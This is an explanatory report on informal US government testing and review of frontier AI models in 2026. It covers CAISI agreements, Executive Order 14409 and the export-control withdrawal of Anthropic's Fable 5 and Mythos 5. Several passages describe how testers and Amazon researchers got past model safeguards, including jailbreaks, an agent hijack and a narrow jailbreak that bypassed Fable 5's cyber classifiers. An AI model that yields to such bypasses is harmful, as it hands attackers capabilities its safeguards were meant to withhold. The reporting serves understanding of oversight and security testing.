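# Informal US government review of frontier AI releases, and the dispute over whether it delayed and then approved GPT-5.6

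## Who tests frontier models for the US government, and on what footing

In 2026, US federal officials began to influence when AI companies released their most capable models and which customers received them first. No statute gives a federal body the power to license an AI model, so the officials relied on voluntary testing agreements, requests and conversations with the companies. The best-known case is OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI offered it to a small group of customers on 26 June 2026, at the government's request, and released it widely on 9 July, after press reports of a "green light" that the White House denied giving. The government's testing system grew out of promises companies made in 2023 and still had no legal force three years later.

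A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. OpenAI's o1 was one in December 2024 but no longer is. Developers often release such models in stages, starting with a limited preview for a small group of customers they choose, followed by general availability, when any ordinary customer can use the model. A trusted partner is an organisation that receives a model before general availability, usually for cyber defence.

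OpenAI's rival Anthropic stopped at the first stage with Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. In the system card, the technical document a developer publishes about a model, Anthropic said it was withholding general availability because of the model's "large increase in capabilities". It offered the model only to a limited set of partners in a defensive cybersecurity programme. OpenAI, by contrast, expected most defenders to use GPT-5.5 and restricted only a variant, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to a limited preview. It had trained that variant mainly to be more permissive on security-related tasks.

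### Why officials worried about cyber capability

Cyber capability means skill at finding flaws in software and turning them into working attacks. Defenders can use the same skill to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them, so it matters a good deal who gets a model first. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of high-severity flaws in popular operating systems, web browsers and other code within about a month. One, in the OpenBSD operating system, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, 99 percent of the flaws were still unfixed, though Anthropic had not yet reported how many had held up under validation.

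The company reported those figures itself, but outside evidence was consistent with them. The UK's AI Security Institute, the British counterpart of the American testers, found that GPT-5.5 was among the strongest models it had tested on cyber tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks, and that the institute concluded the recent gains were not limited to one family of models.

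Frazier (2026) notes in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* that some cyber experts thought the alarm was premature. But it was enough to shift the White House's position. The Trump administration had taken a hands-off approach to AI regulation until Anthropic unveiled Mythos, according to Gold and Holmes in *White House postpones executive order on AI*.

### The agencies and what they can require

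The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does most of the testing. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement-science agency. NIST describes CAISI as industry's primary point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI systems. CAISI cannot stop a launch or compel a developer to hand over an unreleased model, so it sees unreleased models only when their developers agree. It can test a model without the developer's consent only if the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone may download its files. One example is the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI evaluated in April 2026 in a report published by NIST.

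The Commerce Department does have binding authority over exports, which it used in June 2026 to restrict foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. But export law governs who may receive a technology and contains no general procedure for approving new AI models.

The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) is one of two White House offices that also matter. Congress created it in 2021 to coordinate cyber policy across the government. Its director, Sean Cairncross, has about 85 staff and little authority of his own. Frazier quotes an early assessment by John Costello and Mark Montgomery, who found that the law gave the director "few authorities independent of those already vested in the president". On their reading, the director's influence depends on closeness to the president. ONCD was already drafting an AI security policy framework in February 2026, as Washington Technology's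 *White House cyber shop is crafting AI security policy framework* (2026) reported.

The Office of Science and Technology Policy, under Michael Kratsios, advises the president and likewise cannot license a model. Outsiders still recognized its role in the matter. In June, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) addressed a letter to both Cairncross and Kratsios about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings.

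The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts foreign communications, has expertise in hacking and can test models in secret. Several people familiar with the work told Defense One (2026) in May that the agency was testing Mythos. The NSA also depends on the developers' consent. Speaking of a voluntary programme in August, its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said, "We want access to all the models," according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The Treasury Department has no legal power over model releases either. It became involved through Secretary Scott Bessent, who pressed the administration to act on the risk to banks and critical infrastructure, reportedly because he thought Cairncross was too slow.

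The government had not settled which of these bodies should lead. In May the Washington Post reported that Commerce officials were resisting a White House proposal to put an AI evaluation centre inside the intelligence community. A developer that wanted to satisfy the government therefore had to satisfy several offices, and none of them could issue a permit.

### Voluntary testing from 2023 to 2025

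In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, promised the Biden White House that they would put their systems through internal and external security testing before release. There was no penalty for breaking the promise. That October President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, to require developers to tell the Commerce Department about training runs above a set amount of computation and to share the results of their own safety tests. Once they had reported, developers could release a model without waiting for a response. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement.

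The testing arrangements outlasted Biden's order because they were based on agreements with the companies. After the order, the government had set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST, and in August 2024 the institute signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI and another with Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum gave the institute access to major new models before and after their public release, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements in return. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that they also did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover all the frontier companies.

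The first published result concerned an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and came out in November 2024, four weeks after the model's release. The American institute tried publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, and they worked in most cases. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* records that Anthropic had the findings before it released the model on 22 October.

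In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI. Observers expected it to shift from safety towards speeding up the industry, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), but the testing continued. OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 has a section on CAISI's evaluation of the model's biological capabilities.

### One test, step by step

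The fullest public description of such a test covers OpenAI's o1, which the American institute, then called the US AI Safety Institute, tested with its British counterpart before the model's release in December 2024 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The testers had access for a limited time, to a version that lacked some of the safeguards OpenAI planned for the public release. They also had to work around the model's trouble using software tools and formatting its output.

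Staff tested the model in three areas: biology, cyber capability, and software and AI development. They first ran trial versions of the tests on a small "development set" of tasks and read the results by hand, looking for faults in the set-up that might make the model seem weaker than it was. They then adjusted the prompts and the test environment and ran all the tests. Some faults remained, so they fixed what they could and ran all the tests again.

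In the cyber tests, the model worked as an agent, taking a series of actions towards a goal. The testers' software sent it a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of the steps so far. The model replied with a command, which the software ran in a virtual environment isolated from other systems. The software then returned the output to the model for the next step.

The American cyber tasks came from Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from professional-level hacking competitions. Solving one means exploiting a weakness to recover a hidden string of text, the "flag", and submitting it as proof. The model had ten attempts at each challenge and up to 100 messages per attempt. The main measure, Pass@10, is the share of challenges the model solved at least once. Counting any success in ten makes sense because an attacker can usually see whether an attack has worked and try again if it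 hasn't.

On that measure, o1 solved 45 percent of the challenges (18), against 35 percent (14) for the best older model. The formula the institutes used for their error bars gives a standard error of about 8 percentage points on o1's score, so its lead is less certain than it looks. The British results didn't show a clear lead either. On 47 other challenges, o1 matched the best older model at the "cybersecurity apprentice" level (46 percent each) and did worse at the easier "technical non-expert" level (79 percent against 90).

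To supplement the numerical results, cyber specialists from the institute, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (the civilian agency for network defence) read transcripts of the attempts and judged how closely the tasks resembled real work. The institutes sent their initial findings to OpenAI before the release and published a report the same month.

The government did not restrict what OpenAI could do after reading the results. The memorandum had no legal force, and the test had no failing score. The institutes state in a disclaimer that readers should not take the results as an indication of whether a system is "safe or appropriate for release". A low score could not clear the model because they had measured some capabilities of one early version, over a short period, and expected users to find ways of getting more out of the model than they had.

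Developers do still act on findings. In 2025 CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and kept testing it after release. Its team found two flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker. Combined with a technique for hijacking the agent, the flaws let the team take control of the computer systems the agent could reach in about half of its attempts. OpenAI says in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it fixed the flaws within one business day. But a company has its own reasons to fix flaws in a product it is already selling. It is less clear whether a company would hold back a finished model for weeks because of a worrying score, and the agreements left that decision to the company.

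### What makes a review informal

Testing of this kind can do without much procedure as long as nothing hangs on the result. Matters change once a developer holds a launch until officials are content. Informal review, then, is government examination of a planned release that lacks four things:

- a published standard, from which the developer could tell in advance what result would satisfy the officials;
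- a deadline, after which it could go ahead without an answer;
- a written decision, from which outsiders could later establish whether the government had objected, consented or merely stopped asking questions;
- an appeal to someone other than the officials who raised the concern.

OpenAI had none of the four when it submitted o1, and had little reason to mind, since it could launch whenever it liked.

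### The agreements of May 2026

On 4 May 2026 the New York Times reported that the administration was considering an executive order that could make several agencies responsible for safety testing new models. A White House official dismissed talk of possible orders as speculation, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Unnamed sources at leading developers said the companies were cooperating with the White House partly to avoid "more draconian steps", as Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) put it. That motive is believable, and it makes the cooperation harder to call voluntary.

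The next day the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic remained under renegotiated versions of their 2024 memoranda, so five leading developers now had some kind of arrangement. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards so testers could see everything a model was able to do, including what it would normally refuse. Specialists from other agencies could take part through a task force called TRAINS, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings.

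Officials also wanted to rely less on the companies. A former federal official told CyberScoop, in *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, that the intelligence agencies had needed "a lot of hand holding" from developers in earlier tests but now felt ready to examine models themselves. The announcement covered access and research, but it included no standard for an acceptable result and no procedure for objecting to a release.

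The announcement disappeared from the department's website within a week. Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, that on 11 May the link led to an error page and later to CAISI's site. Neither the department nor the White House immediately responded to her request for comment. The deletion does not show that anyone had cancelled the agreements. NIST's site carries a version of the announcement dated 5 May, and later that month David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, reportedly cited the companies' consent to CAISI testing when he urged the president not to sign an executive order on the subject.

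## The executive order of June 2026: early access without a licence

The executive order that Sacks opposed originated in Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview from general availability. In its announcement of 7 April 2026, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison on his weblog, Anthropic said it first needed safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, and that it planned to refine them on a less risky Opus model.

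Project Glasswing was Anthropic's defensive programme for selected partners. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorganChase, and Fortune (2026) reported roughly 40 further organisations. There is no public evidence that an official asked Anthropic to restrict access. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Anthropic had offered to help the government evaluate the model, but it wasn't clear that anyone had accepted.

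### Whether officials limited access to Mythos Preview

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went to the White House on 17 April, while the administration was seeking wider access to the model, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). Later that month, Anthropic proposed adding roughly 70 companies and organisations to the programme, for a total of about 120.

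Administration officials told the company they opposed the plan, according to *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*, a Wall Street Journal report syndicated in the Hindustan Times. The Journal's unnamed sources said that officials worried about security, and that some also feared Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many users without hampering the government's own use of the model.

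Lowenkron and Anderson (2026) reported the same opposition for Bloomberg in *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access*, citing an administration official who also asked for anonymity. That official may have been one of the Journal's sources, so the two reports may not be independent. Anthropic's reply made them more believable, though, because it disputed one of the reasons for the opposition without denying that officials had objected. A spokesperson said that "Compute is not a constraint" and that the company was talking with the government about "bringing additional parties in", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

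On 22 May, more than three weeks after the reports, Anthropic still had about 50 partners and planned to work with US and allied governments on adding others, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026). On 2 June it announced the expansion, which added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that this followed "several weeks of close collaboration" with several parties, including the US government.

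Officials may therefore have delayed the expansion by about five weeks, and Anthropic eventually added twice as many organisations as it had first proposed. But Anthropic also had its own reasons to move slowly. Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos on the day of the announcement. Each new partner also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

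It also had reason to go along with officials who had no legal power over the rollout. Earlier in the year the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", and the government had designated it a supply chain risk, a label usually reserved for foreign adversaries. Two court cases were under way, and both sides were trying to repair the relationship.

### The draft Trump declined to sign

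During these talks, the White House was drafting an order that would give officials a regular way to see such models early. Two people with knowledge of the discussions told Gold and Holmes that one version allowed up to 90 days for review, while some of the companies preferred a shorter period, such as 14 days.

The length of the window matters because developers release models so often. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute pointed to a recent three-month period in which six models came out. If all six had qualified and the government had used the full window each time, testers would have been testing about six models at once with a 90-day window, two with a 30-day window and one with a 14-day window. An industry source also told Axios it was unclear whether a developer could share a model with allied countries'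 testers during the 90 days.

Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May in front of technology executives. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the executives were already in the air. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and that he did not want anything to get in the way of America's lead over China. "I really thought that could've been a blocker," he added. He did not say which aspects he meant.

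The remaining details come from unnamed sources. According to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), Sacks, Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Semafor credited the three with persuading the White House to call off the signing. Sacks reportedly warned that a federal review could slow innovation and that a voluntary framework would someday become mandatory. Some of the people who spoke to Nextgov/FCW for *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said instead that several chief executives couldn't attend. That may have contributed, but a scheduling problem would not explain why the White House then changed the text.

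Neither the industry nor Trump's allies were united against the order. OpenAI supported it, according to a person who spoke to Semafor. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative figures had just asked Trump to go further and make testing mandatory.

The postponement changed little in the order, judging by a leaked copy of the draft printed in full in Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. The draft already contained the disclaimer of any licensing requirement, word for word, so the disclaimer was not a concession to Sacks. The White House cut the 90 days to 30 and added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials to consult. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) considers only the first change substantive. Sean Cooksey of the lobbying firm BGR Group, formerly counsel to Vice President Vance, thought Sacks had perhaps won the battle over delay but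 "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway". Trump signed the order in private on 2 June.

### Section 3, clause by clause

Most of Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns the government's own cyber defences. Section 3 covers frontier models. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days, until 1 August, to produce a test and a procedure, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department. The order does not name CAISI, which had done most of the testing until then.

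Section 3(a) calls for a classified benchmarking process to measure a model's advanced cyber capabilities. It also calls for a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA sets that threshold after consulting other officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets secret criteria, and that the public cannot comment on those criteria, as it usually can on a federal standard. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, describes the process as one "against which industry may assess their models", which developers could do only if officials showed them much of the process.

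Section 3(b) provides for the procedure, a voluntary framework designed with developers, under which a developer would be able to do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model, under confidentiality and security protections, for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners";
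- work with the government to select the trusted partners that get early access.

The NSA director sets the threshold, but the order does not name the official who applies it to a particular model. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offered a week would comply. The developer and the government select partners jointly, much as Anthropic and the administration had reportedly been doing over Mythos Preview, but the order does not say what happens if the two disagree. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, conceded that joint selection gave officials "a lever to pick winners and losers", because companies left off the list may be less prepared for new attacks.

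Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 "shall be construed to authorize" a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. Preclearance here means government approval that a developer must obtain before going ahead. The clause stops an agency from citing section 3 as its authority to require a licence, but it does not forbid an official to ask a developer to wait. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) slightly overstates the clause by describing it as explicitly prohibiting mandatory requirements of this kind.

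Two provisions near the end of the order narrow the protection further. Section 5(a) preserves agencies' powers under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, against two Anthropic models. Under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. A developer that thought officials had imposed a licence in disguise could not sue them for breaching section 3(c) and would need another legal ground.

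### What the 30 days come before

Section 3(b)(ii) counts the 30 days back from a model's release to "other trusted partners", as the Congressional Research Service and BGR Group correctly reported. The word "other" implies that the government is the first trusted partner. Many reports instead counted back from public release. NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* said that companies would submit models up to 30 days "before releasing them to the public". The specialist outlet The Record made the same mistake, as did PBS News' *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026), which carried an Associated Press story, and *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS.

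CyberScoop made the same mistake before the order was signed. It described the May draft as allowing 90 days of study before public release, although the draft had the same wording about trusted partners as the signed order.

To see the difference, suppose a developer gives the government a covered model on 1 September, allows it the full period, and wants trusted partners to have the model three weeks before everyone else.

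| What the period comes before | Government access | Trusted partners | General availability | Total wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release to trusted partners, 30 days (signed order) | 1 September | 1 October | 22 October | 51 days |
| Public release, 30 days (the common misreading) | 1 September | 10 September | 1 October | 30 days |
| Release to trusted partners, 90 days (May draft) | 1 September | 30 November | 21 December | 111 days |

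Under the correct reading, the public waits three weeks longer, and the government alone has early access to the model for 30 days instead of nine. The order sets no length for the trusted partners' stage, so the total delay can exceed 30 days. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their release timelines should allow for up to 30 days of government access. Developers that also plan a stage for trusted partners have to allow more time.

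The wording matters for a model like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic never planned to release to the public. A period counted back from public release would never have started, but one counted back from the first partners' access on 7 April would have begun on 8 March. The signed wording covers a model that goes only to selected companies, which is the situation that alarmed officials in April.

### What the order left open

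The order defines a covered frontier model only by reference to a threshold that the NSA had yet to set. Freshfields, another law firm, observed that this gave the agencies significant discretion over how many models the framework would reach. Depending on the threshold, it could cover every major release by the leading developers or only a model like Mythos Preview.

A developer that declines to take part also faces no consequence. The Congressional Research Service warned that coverage would have gaps if major developers stayed out, and that the review might be too short to identify the risks. The signed order doesn't say what officials should do if a developer does take part and the tests turn up something alarming. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns*, reported the day before the planned signing that the draft put off that question too.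 If officials and the developer disagree about a result on the thirtieth day, the developer can legally release the model, though officials can still ask it not to.

The order also made no provision for models released before the framework existed. The agencies had until 1 August to design it, and they reportedly finished in August without publishing the result. A developer planning a launch in June or July had no threshold to measure its model against and no procedure to follow. The order did not require developers to wait, but it made clear that the government wanted to see such models first. Both stages of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launch took place after the order was issued and before the framework was finished.

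### Whether the framework was voluntary in practice

The White House presented the order as a partnership with industry and contrasted it with the Biden administration's "top-down regulatory approach". The text supports that account as far as legal duties go, because developers do not have to submit anything and agencies cannot use section 3 to make them. Insurance Journal described the order similarly in its headline, *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026).

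Other readers doubted that the framework would stay voluntary. Ropes & Gray argued that voluntary frameworks tend to become expected standards of care once most of an industry has joined, and that companies which sit out "may face informal pressure or reputational risk". In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights accepted that section 3(c) ruled out "an FDA for AI", which would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. But it thought section 3 laid the groundwork for a mandatory system, above all through a benchmark for telling when a model has become dangerous. The Center welcomed that prospect, which Sacks and his allies feared.

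The two sides disagree mainly about what would happen to a developer that declined, and hardly at all about the order's text. The order attaches no penalty to declining, but the government is a large customer and has powers under other laws, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had shown how far officials might go against a company that refused them. That dispute is only indirect evidence, because it was about the terms of military use rather than the release of a model, but a developer deciding whether to hand over a model would have good reason to consider it.

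Frazier and Rozenshtein made the best case for the order, in an article written between its postponement and its signing. They argued that cancelling the order would not remove government influence over releases, because officials would still get access through back channels, on terms that changed from case to case. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, had called this arrangement "opaque and essentially lawless". The Mythos episode supports their argument, since officials reportedly opposed Anthropic's expansion when no order was in place.

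Their argument depends on the order replacing those back channels with rules, and section 3 contains few. The standard is secret. The 30-day limit applies to the government's early access, not to the time officials may take to raise objections. The section doesn't provide for a written decision or an appeal. The agencies could have added any of the missing rules when they designed the framework. Until they finished it, an official who wanted to influence a launch had to tell the company, as officials had reportedly done in April.

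## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: withdrawn after release

In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released a model, US officials pressed the company to take it offline. When Anthropic did not, the Commerce Department issued an order under export law, and Anthropic withdrew two models from all customers worldwide.

### Launch and shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June, a week after Trump signed the executive order. The two share one underlying model. Fable 5 went to ordinary customers and had filters meant to block dangerous cyber requests. Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, had fewer safeguards and went only to Project Glasswing partners.

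Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak that got past Fable 5's filters and had it identify flaws in software. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026), and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House on Thursday 11 June. Two sources familiar with Amazon said he raised it on a call already scheduled to discuss something else. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported instead that Jassy called Treasury Secretary Bessent to express concern. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

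Accounts of Friday 12 June come mostly from unnamed people on the two sides, who disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get the company to pull the model. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which relays a Politico report, also says officials sought a voluntary takedown. But an Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details. A source familiar with the company told Fortune (2026) that nobody had mentioned such a threat before. Both versions could be true if the morning's talks were about a jailbreak and officials only later called it a threat to national security.

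The models were still online when the 90-minute deadline passed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the Commerce Department's directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) later said that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply with the directive, but Axios' timeline puts that deadline almost three hours before the directive existed in writing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day that a US official had confirmed that Commerce sent the directive.

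### How an export control reaches a hosted model

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. It required Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, until further notice. He threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company failed to comply, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

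The document was an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) privately tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular export, without first publishing a rule. The head of BIS, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments take part in reviewing ordinary licence applications.

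An export order could affect people inside the United States because of the "deemed exports" rule, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States legally counts as exporting it to that person's home country. For example, a company that shows controlled blueprints to a visiting French engineer in Texas has exported them to France. The rule does not cover US citizens or lawful permanent residents.

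Commerce applied this idea to a model that stays on its developer's servers and answers prompts that customers send over the internet. If answering a prompt counts as a release, Anthropic exports Fable 5 whenever a Canadian citizen in Chicago uses it. Blocking foreign IP addresses would not have been enough, because that user's address is American. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company shut out all users because the directive took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The directive also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

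A developer that already verified its users' citizenship could presumably have kept serving Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised other developers and their customers to consider whether they needed such controls.

It is doubtful that export law covers remote access to a model. BIS said in three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacked that power.

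The best argument for Commerce concerns distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of an existing one. A foreign laboratory that sends enough questions can copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining the model, and Anthropic has complained of this. But Harvard Law Review points out that the regulations exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports. Engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, yet that possibility does not make object code a controlled release. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make an answer from Fable 5 a controlled release. Commerce has a better case for foreign employees who work directly with the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

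Lutnick cited two legal grounds, a statute on interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security and a rule on exports that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the models' publicly reported offensive abilities gave the second ground some factual basis, but found no precedent for applying it to every foreign person regardless of country. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive annulled.

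The legal scholar Peter Swire told Scientific American that the administration's real goal was "to block use by everyone, Americans included". The sequence of events supports him, since officials had asked Anthropic to take the models down altogether before they turned to export law. The directive did not forbid Americans from using the models, but they lost access too because Anthropic could not tell which of its users were American.

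### What the consultation before launch was worth

Anthropic had been in touch with officials for weeks before the launch. A source close to the company told Axios that it had notified the government several times about the 9 June release and that the government had not objected. Two days later, Axios reported Anthropic's stronger claim that it had received "explicit approval" to deploy Fable.

No public document settles whether the US government approved the release or only stayed silent. Anthropic claimed neither in its statement of 12 June. It wrote that it had worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations to test Fable's safeguards, for thousands of hours in total. If officials had approved the release in writing, the company would probably have mentioned it that evening.

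The officials quoted by Axios did not dispute that they had known about the launch, but complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, one official said the company had not taken a request to fix problems seriously enough, given the expectations set before the rollout. But the order was only a week old at the launch, and the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) noted that the directive came before the classified testing process could have been in place. Officials may have had understandings with Anthropic about Fable 5, but the order itself set no procedure that the company could have violated.

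The withdrawal showed other developers that consulting officials offered little protection. Once a senior official changed their mind, Anthropic could not hold the government to an earlier lack of objection, or even to verbal approval. Regulators could also have reopened a formal approval, because Amazon's finding was new evidence, but they would normally have had to give reasons and hear the company's response before acting. Anthropic instead received a phone call, followed by a letter that did not describe the problem.

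### The dispute over the jailbreak

Two news agencies that saw the letter described it differently. Bloomberg wrote that Lutnick did not say why the restrictions were necessary. Freifeld reported for Reuters that Lutnick had warned of an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. The reports are compatible because Lutnick cited the risk named in the regulation without explaining why Fable 5 or Mythos 5 posed it.

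The jailbreak explanation came from Anthropic and unnamed officials. Kessler gave Congress a slightly different account in July, saying the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When pressed on whether BIS had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global. S&P Global's report of the hearing does not mention any findings.

Anthropic replied on the first evening that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company had not heard of any such jailbreak leading to a harmful result.

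That claim is weaker than saying nobody could get around the safeguards. Anthropic had warned at launch that some jailbreaks would succeed. It distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock a specific behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviour, and it reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. The model's main cyber filters are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Anthropic had set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so a jailbreak that got past them would often unlock only routine security work. Anthropic believed this was all Amazon's jailbreak had done.

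Anthropic published more detail after two and a half weeks of talks. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. In Anthropic's tests, many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, including its Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same attack code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller and older models.

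If those tests are right, the examples in Amazon's report gave an attacker nothing new. The tests are weaker evidence about what a more determined attacker might have obtained from Fable 5 with the same method. An administration official told Axios that other models did not count as national security threats because none surpassed the bar set by Mythos. So officials were worried about the model behind the filters, while Anthropic was judging what the jailbreak had produced. They could disagree about whether Fable 5 should stay online even if both were right about the facts.

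Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic. The company had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, and she told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, organised an open letter to Lutnick and National Cyber Director Cairncross. It had over 40 signatories by the evening of 14 June, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). SC Media later counted 126, including at least 26 current or former chief security officers and 21 chief executives.

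The signatories wanted the government to lift the directive and to base future restrictions on scientific evidence and a transparent process. They argued that the jailbreak only let Fable 5 review code for flaws, which other models could also do, and that the shutdown hurt defenders more than attackers. Zack Korman, co-founder of a security start-up, objected that the letter contradicted itself and that most defenders had no access to Mythos. Davi Ottenheimer, who also opposed the directive, criticised some signatories for playing down abilities they had earlier called a threat.

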